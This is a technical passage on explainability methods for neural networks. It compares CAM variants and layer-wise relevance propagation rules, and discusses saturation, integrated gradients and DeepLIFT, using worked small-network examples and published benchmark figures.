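*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) criticises CAM methods in general for relying on heuristics without a solid theoretical basis. The variants of Grad-CAM differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps. The table shows their maps for class b of the small network. Removing each position separately shows that the true contributions are −1 and 4. The methods use different scales, so only the relative sizes within a map matter.

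| Method | What multiplies an activation | Map for class b before the final ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The channel's average derivative | (1, 2) |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted sum of the channel's positive derivatives | (0.33, 0.44) |
| Score-CAM | A weight based on the score when the channel's map masks the image | (3.0, 4.0) |
| Ablation-CAM | The relative drop in the score when the channel is set to zero | (3.7, 5.3) |
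| LayerCAM | The derivative at that position, if positive | (0, 4) |
| HiResCAM | The derivative at that position | (−1, 4) |

Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM still use one weight per channel, and all three make position 1 look like substantial evidence for b. The same problem appeared in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where the unseen strip accounted for 28.8%, 19.9% and 21.0% of the size of the three methods' maps, respectively.

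**Grad-CAM++** is designed to show every object of a class when an image contains several. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three feature maps, each with 80 positions. The derivative is 1 at 15 positions in the first map, at 4 in the second and at 2 in the third, and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so features that cover a small area contribute little to the map. Grad-CAM++ drops negative derivatives and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient intended to correct for area.

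Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation of that coefficient. When they computed it for VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs, it was usually close to 1/2. A constant coefficient would not correct the three weights in the example, which would still have the ratio 15 to 4 to 2. Without that correction, Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives removed before averaging.

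Lerma and Lucas tested this by darkening the parts of each image that a map ranked low and measuring the probability of the correct class. With Grad-CAM++ maps, the probability was on average 1.24 times as high as with Grad-CAM maps, but only 1.06 times as high as with the positive-derivative version. They also found software that uses only positive derivatives under the name Grad-CAM, so users should check the code before comparing results.

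**LayerCAM** is meant to recover detail that the coarse last layer loses (*MetaCAM*, 2023). It works like HiResCAM but sets negative derivatives to zero first. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) attributes its usability at shallow layers, where most CAM methods fail, to its separate weights for each position. If one channel adds 5 to the score at some position and another subtracts 4, LayerCAM gives 5 there and HiResCAM gives 1. LayerCAM therefore shows where some features support the class, even if others at the same position outweigh them.

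**Score-CAM** and **Ablation-CAM** avoid gradients, which can be close to zero for an important channel whose effect has saturated. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the image and bases the channel's weight on the resulting score. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls. Both need a forward pass for every channel, or 512 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

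Li, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *FD-CAM* that such weights can work poorly for a class with a low score. In one of their images, the network gave "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%, so a change to the image or to a channel may barely move the score for "cat". On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured how quickly the class probability fell as they deleted the highest-ranked regions and how quickly it rose as they inserted them. On the combined measure, where higher is better, Ablation-CAM scored 0.449, LayerCAM 0.437, Score-CAM 0.436, Grad-CAM 0.424 and Grad-CAM++ 0.423. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM need hundreds of extra passes, but Ablation-CAM scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM scored no higher than LayerCAM, which needs only one backward pass.

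## Computing a relevance propagation map

To compute an LRP map, the user must choose the rule that divides the class score at each layer, and this choice can change a region of the map from evidence for a class to evidence against it.

### Conservation and the general formula

A unit j receives the activations x_i through the weights w_ij. Input i contributes z_ij = x_i × w_ij, and z_j is the sum of these contributions plus the bias. In the backward pass, the unit has a relevance R_j and sends part of it to each input. Bach and colleagues call these parts messages. They require a unit's relevance to equal both the sum of the messages it receives and the sum of the messages it sends. These two conditions keep the total relevance constant from the class score down to the pixels.

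Most rules follow one formula:

R_i = Σ_j [q_ij / Σ_h q_hj] × R_j

Here q_ij measures how much input i contributed to unit j, and h runs over all of that unit's inputs. The fractions for one unit add up to 1, so the formula conserves relevance whatever q is.

Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that a map can conserve the score by spreading it equally over all pixels or by assigning it all to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues reject a less obvious example, which divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. If the score is positive, every input then appears to support the class.

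### The propagation rules

In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The symbols l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

| Rule | Measure of contribution, q | Negative contributions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | x × w | Keeps them at full size | As noisy as gradient × input |
| ε | x × w, with ε added to the size of the unit's sum | Keeps them, but shrinks all messages from the unit | Damps units with small sums |
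| γ | x × (w + γw⁺) | Keeps them, but favours positive ones | Falls as γ grows |
| αβ | Positive and negative parts of x × w, divided separately | Gives them a fixed total of −β × R_j | Limits how much a unit can amplify its relevance |
| z⁺ | x × w⁺ | Drops them | No amplification |
| zᴮ | (x − l) × w⁺ + (x − h) × w⁻ | Has none, because q is never negative | No amplification |

The basic rule is also called LRP-0 or LRP-z. It can amplify relevance when large contributions nearly cancel. A unit with contributions of 100 and −99 has a sum of 1, so it sends 100 times its relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. If all layers use the basic rule, such a unit also tends to have little relevance to pass on, which offsets the amplification. The two effects may not offset each other in a map that mixes rules.

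The ε-rule limits this amplification by making the denominator larger. If a unit's sum z_j is positive, the unit passes on a fraction z_j/(z_j + ε) of what it would pass on under the basic rule. With ε = 0.25, that is 80% for a sum of 1 and 99.75% for a sum of 100. The rest disappears from the map, so a large ε leaves the map almost empty.

The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ. It is the same as the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. Its measured effect on faithfulness depends on γ. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) traces the rule to a 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues.

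The αβ-rule distributes α × R_j among the positive contributions to unit j and −β × R_j among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. The name α2β1 means α = 2 and β = 1, while α1β0 is the z⁺-rule when the inputs are not negative. When β is above zero, the rule conserves relevance only at units with contributions of both signs. If a unit has only positive contributions, α2β1 passes on twice the unit's relevance unless the software handles this case separately.

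The zᴮ-rule is for the first layer, where subtracting the training average can make pixel values negative. It measures each pixel from the end of its range that would lower the unit's sum most. In channel 1 at position 1 of the small network, red is 2 and green is 1. If colours range from 0 to 4, the rule gives red a q of 2 and green a q of 3. Green gets the higher q because it is well below its maximum, and its low value helps to keep the channel active. The basic rule gives them 2 and −1. For real images, the range limits l and h must be normalised in the same way as the pixels, separately for each colour.

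### The small network under different rules

Under the basic rule, class a starts with a relevance equal to its score, 1. Each activation receives what it contributed to that score: 2 for channel 1 at position 1, 3 for channel 2 at position 1, and −4 for channel 2 at position 2.

Channel 1 at position 1 got its activation from contributions of 2 (red) and −1 (green), so its relevance of 2 becomes 4 for red and −2 for green. Channel 2 at the same position has a relevance of 3, which splits into 2 for red and 1 for green. The totals at position 1 are 6 for red and −1 for green, which sum to 5. At position 2, red gets −1 and green gets −3. The same steps for b give −2, 1, 1 and 3.

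The next table shows the total relevance at each position for five rules applied at the output layer, with the basic rule applied below that layer. Each channel in this network covers a single position, so any rule that conserves relevance gives the same totals when used below the output layer.

| Rule at the output layer | Map for a | Sum | Map for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (5, −4) | 1 | (−1, 4) | 3 |
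| ε-rule, ε = 1 | (2.5, −2) | 0.5 | (−0.75, 3) | 2.25 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (1.67, −0.67) | 1 | (−0.43, 3.43) | 3 |
| α2β1 | (2, −1) | 1 | (−3, 6) | 3 |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) | 3 |

All the maps except those from the ε-rule sum to the class score, but only the basic rule's values equal the effect of setting a position to zero. For class b, the α2β1 map gives position 1 a value of −3, although that position lowers the score by only 1. For class a, it gives position 2 a value of −1, although that position lowers the score by 4. The α2β1 rule fixes the ratio of positive to negative relevance regardless of the size of the negative contributions.

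The z⁺-rule drops all the evidence against either class. It also understates the evidence for class a. Position 1 raises the score for class a by 5, but the rule distributes only the net score of 1.

A negative class score causes a worse error. If both colour values at position 2 are doubled, its contribution to a becomes −8, which lowers the score to −3. The z⁺-rule then assigns the entire −3 to position 1, the only position that contributes positively to a. The basic rule still assigns that position 5. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the αβ-rule can reverse the signs of a whole map in this way when the logit is negative.

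### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

For the small network, the basic rule gives the same values as gradient × input. This holds for any ReLU network without biases, and the proof goes one layer at a time.

Suppose that each unit in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation: R_j = x_j × g_j. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU unit has x_j = z_j, so its message to input i is

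(x_i × w_ij / z_j) × z_j × g_j = x_i × w_ij × g_j

An inactive unit has an activation of zero, so it passes back no relevance, just as it passes back no derivative in an ordinary backward pass. Adding the messages that reach input i gives x_i × Σ_j w_ij × g_j, where j runs over the active units. By the chain rule, the sum over j is the derivative of the score with respect to x_i. Relevance therefore equals activation times derivative one layer further down as well, and repeating the step extends this relation to the pixels.

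The proof also works with biases if z_j includes them, although the values then no longer add up to the score.

The result means that a map made with only the basic rule has the same noise as a gradient × input map. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, lists avoiding shattered gradients as an advantage of propagation methods, but this cannot be true of the basic rule. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that the basic rule usually gives a noisy map when used throughout a network, so people generally use it only in the upper layers.

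### Deep Taylor decomposition

Many rules conserve relevance, so researchers at first chose among them largely by judgement. Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition in 2015 to try to justify particular rules.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term per input. Each term is the derivative at the reference point multiplied by the difference between the input and its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, the terms alone approximate its value and can serve as the inputs' contributions. A useful reference point of this kind is hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues note that a search near the image can end at a reference image that looks identical to the original, so the difference between them explains little.

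Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. For an active ReLU unit with non-negative inputs, a bias of zero or less, and a relevance equal to its activation, it finds a reference point by reducing all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion until the unit's value reaches zero. The other inputs stay fixed. The value falls linearly and reaches zero no later than the reduced inputs do, because by then the sum has no positive terms left. Each input with a positive weight has changed by an amount proportional to x_i, so the contributions are proportional to x_i × w_ij⁺, which is the z⁺-rule.

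Other ways of choosing the reference give other rules. Searching within the permitted range of pixel values gives the zᴮ-rule. An unrestricted search in the direction in which the unit's value falls fastest gives the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Lee and Millan Arias derive the ε-rule by using an input of all zeros as the reference.

Montavon and colleagues call a map "consistent" if it conserves the score and has no negative values. They acknowledge that ruling out negative values assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. That assumption may suit a network that detects whether one kind of object is present, but a classifier choosing between a cat and a dog will often have evidence against both.

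Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) argue in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that the assumption that a unit's relevance equals its activation holds only at the last layer. In the small network, channel 2 at position 2 has an activation of 4, but under the z⁺-rule its relevance is 0 for class a and 3 for class b. Gu and colleagues also prove that including the higher-order terms of the expansion leads to the same rules, so the first-order approximation is not the reason some maps hardly change with the class.

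The objection is correct for the derivation above, but Montavon and colleagues used a weaker assumption for deep networks. They wrote a unit's relevance as its activation multiplied by a factor that depends on the layers above, and treated that factor as constant while expanding the unit. For class b, the factor for channel 2 at position 2 is 3/4. If the activation halves to 2, the score and the relevance both fall to 1, and the factor becomes 1/2. The factor changes because position 1 contributes negatively to b's score. Without that contribution, the relevance would equal the activation and the factor would stay at 1. The approximation fails here because of the same negative contribution that the z⁺-rule drops. In a network where each unit has a smaller effect on the total, the factor may vary less, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

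### Equivalent networks with different maps

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attribution map. Gradients satisfy this requirement because the derivative depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that LRP fails it because LRP's discrete gradients do not obey the chain rule. But in a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule with biases in the denominator gives the same map as gradient × input, so it satisfies the requirement there.

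We can show that other rules fail by adding an exact copy of channel 2 to the small network. At position 1, we give the original a weight of 1 in score b and the copy a weight of −1. The copy's weight is zero everywhere else. The two contributions cancel, so the new network gives the same scores as the old one for every input.

| Rule at the output layer | Original map for b | Map after adding the copy |
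|---|---|---|
| Basic | (−1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (−0.43, 3.43) | (0.60, 2.40) |
| α2β1 | (−3, 6) | (−0.43, 3.43) |
| z⁺-rule | (0, 3) | (1.29, 1.71) |

The z⁺-rule includes the new contribution of 3 at position 1 but not the −3 that cancels it, so position 1 gets 43% of the relevance for b, although removing that position would still raise the score. The γ-rule changes the sign of position 1's relevance.

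The ε-rule fails for another reason. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But with ε = 1, a unit whose sum rises from 1 to 10 now passes on 10/11 of its relevance instead of 1/2.

This is a defect if the maps are used to compare what two models respond to, because equivalent models should then receive equal maps. But someone studying a network's internal computation might want to see that two of its channels cancel. Either way, a difference between two models' LRP maps does not prove that the models respond differently to their inputs.

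### A map for a real network

The usual solution to the noise of the basic rule and the missing evidence of the z⁺-rule is a composite, which uses different rules at different depths. For a convolutional network with fully connected layers at the end, the procedure is:

1. Switch the network to inference mode and merge each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it.
2. Run the image through the network and save the activations.
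3. Give the chosen logit a relevance equal to its value, and give the other logits zero.
4. Use the basic rule or the ε-rule with a small ε in the fully connected layers.
5. Use the γ-rule or an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.
6. Use the zᴮ-rule or the flat rule in the first layer. The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs.
7. Add up the relevance of each pixel's colour channels, then compare the total with the logit.

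Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the version with the αβ-rule as a best practice that had developed without measurements to support it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) used it on geoscience networks. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and the zᴮ-rule near the input.

The signed rules are used near the output because the last layers combine evidence for and against a class, and their logits can be negative. The z⁺-rule suits the convolutional layers because a long chain of basic-rule steps would accumulate noise there, and the ReLUs below normally supply the non-negative activations the z⁺-rule requires. The choice of α may also depend on the network. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues report that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the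 deeper GoogleNet.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites by measuring the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside the box around an object. They divided this share by the box's share of the image area, so a uniform map scored 1. They first checked that the networks relied mainly on the objects. Covering the object with the average colour lowered the score of the correct class more than covering the rest of the image. They then computed maps for about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs with CaffeNet and for 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16.

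| Rules | CaffeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and the flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1 throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Uniform map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The basic rule did better than the uniform αβ-rule on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's weak result on VGG-16 to that network's greater depth, although the photographs also differed.

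The composites' advantage depends partly on the measure, which gives extra weight to small objects. Without that weighting, the average share of relevance inside the box on ImageNet was 69.0% for the composite with α = 1 and 69.9% for the αβ-rule with α = 1 throughout. The results are a good reason to use a composite for finding small objects, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness, as are other overlap scores.

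Applying the flat rule to more layers also makes the map coarser. Kohlbrenner and colleagues extended the rule from the input to the first three convolutional layers, and then to all the convolutional and pooling layers. The last version replaced fur patterns with a coarse map of the animal, similar to a class activation map but with negative values. The flat rule is unsuitable for fully connected layers because it would erase all information about location.

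Software can send all the relevance from a max-pooling cell to the largest activation, as Gu and colleagues did, or divide it in proportion to the activations, as deep Taylor decomposition does. If a cell has a relevance of 8 and its inputs are 3 and 1, the first method gives (8, 0) and the second gives (6, 2). For average pooling, the basic rule also gives (6, 2), but Gu and colleagues divided the relevance equally, which gives (4, 4) and would assign 4 even to an input of zero.

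If the denominator of the propagation rule includes the bias, a unit whose inputs contribute 3 and whose bias is 1 passes on only three quarters of its relevance. If the inputs contribute 5 and the bias is −1, it passes on five quarters. Bach and colleagues suggest that the missing or extra relevance can be redistributed among the inputs, while Gu and colleagues bypass biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that keeps its share of the relevance.

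A total that differs from the logit is therefore not necessarily a bug. One way to check an implementation is to set all the biases to zero after merging the normalisation layers, and use the basic rule throughout. For a ReLU network, the map should then match gradient × input, and its values should add up to the new logit.

**Batch normalisation.** At inference, this layer subtracts a stored mean m from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale c and adds a learned shift d. Applied directly after a convolution with weights w and bias b, it is equivalent to a single convolution with

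w′ = w × c/s and b′ = (b − m) × c/s + d

Merging a normalisation layer into the preceding convolution does not change the network's outputs, but it can change an LRP map. Suppose the inputs to a convolutional unit contribute 6 and the unit has no bias. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and no shift, the normalised value is 1. After merging, the inputs contribute 3 and the bias is −2, so the basic rule gives the inputs three times the unit's relevance. If the relevance instead passed through the normalisation layer unchanged, the inputs would receive exactly the unit's relevance. When the scale is negative, bypassing the layer also makes the z⁺-rule select the wrong inputs, because inputs that lower the convolution's sum raise the unit's final activation.

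Where a skip connection adds two values, the basic rule divides the sum's relevance between them in proportion to their values. If the values are 5 and −4 and the sum's relevance is 1, they receive relevances of 5 and −4. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing by absolute size instead, which gives 0.56 and 0.44. This prevents amplification, but a value that lowered the sum now appears to have supported it, a fault that Bach and colleagues identified.

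### Software

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, but early implementations were slow. Gu and colleagues reported that computing a map for VGG-16 took 30 seconds with the original authors' CPU-only code and 0.18 seconds with their own GPU version. Assigning the right rule to every part of a network is now the harder problem, and *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* also gives this as the reason LRP is difficult to implement.

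Lee and Millan Arias, who develop a competing library, reviewed the available ones in December 2025 and considered Zennit the most flexible and up to date. They described Captum and iNNvestigate as harder to customise, citing a 2021 paper by Zennit's developers. Zennit works with PyTorch and lets users assign rules to layers, combine rules into composites and adapt unfamiliar structures with components called canonizers. LXT, built on Zennit, adds rules for attention and supports a fixed list of transformer models.

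The DynamicLRP library assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of whole layers. PyTorch normally saves only the values it needs for derivatives. The derivative of a sum with respect to either term is 1, so PyTorch does not save the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues down the network until it finds saved values from which it can recompute the terms, and then completes the postponed steps.

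DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 different networks. This coverage does not establish that each rule suited the network. Users of any of these libraries should report which rule they applied to each group of layers and how they treated biases and normalisation.

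## Checking whether saturation hides evidence

Saturation inside the network can hide strong evidence, so a blank area in a map does not always mean that the network did not use that part of the image. Unlike softmax saturation, this kind of saturation can blank out some entries in the map and leave others intact.

### An inactive ReLU and a flattened tanh

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

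f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

f rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. A small change to x does not reactivate it, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

Basic LRP also assigns x zero relevance. The output of 1 is the sum of a bias of 1 and the ReLU's contribution of −1 × 0, so the bias receives all the relevance. The γ- and z⁺-rules give the same result, because a unit with zero activation contributes nothing under any rule that multiplies activations by weights.

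Saturation looks different with tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At an input of 5, tanh is 0.9999 and its slope is only 0.00018, so gradient × input is about 0.0009. LRP gives the input a relevance of about 0.9999, because it assigns the whole output to the only input.

### Does LRP solve the problem?

Two papers from 2017 disagree on whether LRP misses evidence when a network saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP and the related method DeepLIFT avoid this problem by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, who developed DeepLIFT, write that the original LRP rules equal gradient × input up to a scaling factor and therefore miss evidence when the network saturates.

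Whether saturation hides evidence depends on the activation function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP's ε-rule, with a negligible ε, is an ordinary backward pass that replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.

For a ReLU, the ratio of output to input equals the gradient, since both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Shrikumar and colleagues are therefore right about ReLU networks, including the example that Sundararajan and colleagues chose. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between zero and the current input, which stays well above zero even where the curve is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues are right about tanh networks without biases, where LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline, as Ancona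 and colleagues show.

With biases, LRP can make the opposite mistake and give too much credit to an input that barely affects the output. For tanh(x + 5) at x = 1, it gives x one sixth of the output, or 0.17, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by only 0.00008. LRP's ratio of output to input is also unsuitable for functions that are not zero at zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed on digit classifiers with such functions and concentrated the attribution on a few pixels.

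These results concern the basic rule and the ε-rule. Under the z⁺-rule, the outcome can depend on how a ReLU network implements saturation. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals f(x). At x = 2, its two units have activations of 2 and 1, and basic LRP again gives x a total relevance of 0. The z⁺-rule drops the second unit's negative contribution and gives x the full 1, although it gave x a relevance of 0 in the first version. A user of a composite map normally does not know which version the network has learned.

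### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

To compute the attribution for the chosen output f at x = 2 from a baseline of 0, we can take the gradient at ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1.9. The slope is 1 at the first five points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

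The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large. Because the method uses only gradients, two networks that compute the same function get the same map.

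DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the baseline, one for the input and one backward pass. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope at each activation function with the change in output divided by the change in input. In f, moving from x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5. Multiplying this ratio by the two weights of −1 and by the change of 2 in x gives 1.

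The same rule removes a sudden jump in gradient × input. In an example by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU has a bias of −10. At x = 9.9, its output and gradient × input are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient × input assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to x.

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually gave results close to those of integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation. The approximation failed in networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT's values may not add up to the change in the output. Like LRP, DeepLIFT can give different maps for networks that compute the same function.

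With a black baseline, both methods give the same result as gradient × input for the small network from the earlier sections. In a ReLU network without biases, like this one, dimming the whole image scales every activation by the same factor and doesn't change which units are active, so the gradient is constant along the path from the baseline to the image. A ReLU network needs biases for its score to flatten as an image brightens, and most real networks have them.

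### When one feature can stand in for another

Shrikumar and colleagues use a second small network, y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), to show that removing features one at a time can also miss evidence when the output is saturated. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. An image classifier might behave this way if it recognises a dog from either its ears or its nose.

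The next table compares this case with the previous ones and with y = min(x₁, x₂), which needs both inputs. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Basic LRP | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Drop when each input is removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(x), x = 5 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
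| min(x₁ + x₂, 1), inputs 1 and 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| min(x₁, x₂), inputs 1 and 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the third row, no fixed pair of scores can predict the effect of every removal. Both scores must be 0 to predict the effect of removing either input alone, but they must add up to 1 to predict the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared can predict the effects of removals of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

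They found signs of the same conflict in a digit classifier. When they deleted pixels in the order given by each map, the score at first changed faster with the map made by removing one pixel at a time. After about 20 pixels, it changed more with the integrated-gradients map. They attribute this to areas with many white pixels, where each pixel can be dispensable although the area as a whole is not.

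In the last row of the table, integrated gradients gives x₂ zero attribution, even though removing x₂ would lower y from 1 to 0. This happens because x₂ is larger than x₁ all along the straight path, so its slope is always zero. The result does not violate the requirement that a feature that changes the prediction must receive a non-zero attribution, because Sundararajan and colleagues apply the requirement only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. They compare their result with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features and give each input 0.5. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues call it misleading to give one input all the credit. Their second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and also gives each input 0.5. The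 equal split is more informative for someone who wants to know which inputs the output depended on.

Cancellation can also hide evidence. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing. When both are 1, the unit outputs 0, but removing x₂ would raise the output to 0.9. Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all assign zero to both inputs. RevealCancel assigns 0.45 and −0.45, which have the right signs but are half the size they should be. In the fully connected networks Dejl and colleagues examined, an average of 49% of neurons were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods missed. Their attribution experiments used tabular data, so this figure may not carry over to image classifiers.

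### Where Grad-CAM can saturate

Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so saturation in earlier layers does not affect it. If a feature has flattened out at a high activation, the feature map still contains that activation. Saturation in later layers affects Grad-CAM as it does any other gradient method.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and the class score is

y = tanh(A₁) + 0.1 × A₂

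where A₁ and A₂ are the channels' total activations. Channel 1 has an activation of 5 on the left and channel 2 has an activation of 1 on the right. All other activations are zero. The derivative is 0.00018 at both positions of channel 1 and 0.1 at both positions of channel 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Drop in the score after removal | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 4.5 | 0.09 |
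| Integrated gradients from feature maps of zero | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Grad-CAM makes the right side look about 110 times as important as the left, although the left contributes ten times as much. The derivatives within each channel are equal, so averaging them changes nothing and HiResCAM would give the same map. Ablation-CAM correctly ranks the left side higher but exaggerates the difference, because it multiplies the drop in the score by the activation.

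The error cannot occur at the last layer of a standard ResNet, because the steps above it are linear, but it can occur in VGG-16 or at an earlier layer of a ResNet.

### A test with hand-built networks

Nobody knows in advance which inputs a map should highlight for a trained network. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by setting the weights by hand. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information in memory cells. Its gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much a cell keeps, adds and outputs.

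One network checked whether a string contained any of four pairs of letters in order, such as "a" followed later by "b". It counted letters in its cells, using a tanh to produce each count, and a single setting, u, controlled how saturated each tanh was. For the string "accb", gradient × input gave every letter a score of zero once u reached 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64.

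However, those values changed with u. The maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed visibly, although the counts in the three networks differed by less than 0.001. The networks behave almost identically on real strings, but integrated gradients also uses the partial letters along the path, where the tanh rises at a different speed in each network.

LRP failed in a network that decided whether a string had more a's than b's. Its one memory cell went up for every a and down for every b. After an equal number of each, the cell was back near zero, and LRP often gave all the letters up to that point nothing. Hao varied how close the gates came to exactly 1 and tested 1,000 random strings:

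| Gate value | Average cell value after equal counts | Accuracy | Strings with a blank stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | −0.0013 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 1.000 (setting 8) | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 1.000 (setting 12) | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

The blank stretches are wrong, since each *a* in them raised the final count and each *b* lowered it. Saturated gates made the letters cancel almost exactly, and a cell with a value of zero receives no relevance to pass back. The ε-rule loses more relevance. Hao used ε = 0.001, so a cell with the average value in the last row passes on only about 0.3% of what it would under the basic rule.

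LRP did better in a third network, which predicted the next closing bracket in strings such as "([". Very large weights saturated its tanh functions so strongly that gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients were zero everywhere. LRP correctly highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one. Integrated gradients probably failed because the tanh saturates so close to the baseline that the numerical steps miss the change. Checking whether the attributions sum to the difference between the network's output and its baseline output would reveal such an error.

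Hao also removed the highest-ranked letter repeatedly until a string no longer contained any of the four pairs. In the counting network, this meant removing 47.5% of the string on average with integrated gradients, close to the best possible 42.7%, compared with 64.3% with LRP and 65.7% with gradient × input. In a second network that gave the same answers by tracking states instead of counts, all three methods required removing about 95%, roughly the same as removing letters at random. Avoiding saturation was therefore not enough to make integrated gradients reliable. The networks are small and artificial, so these tests can show that a method fails but not how often it fails in practice.

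### Saturated stretches of the path

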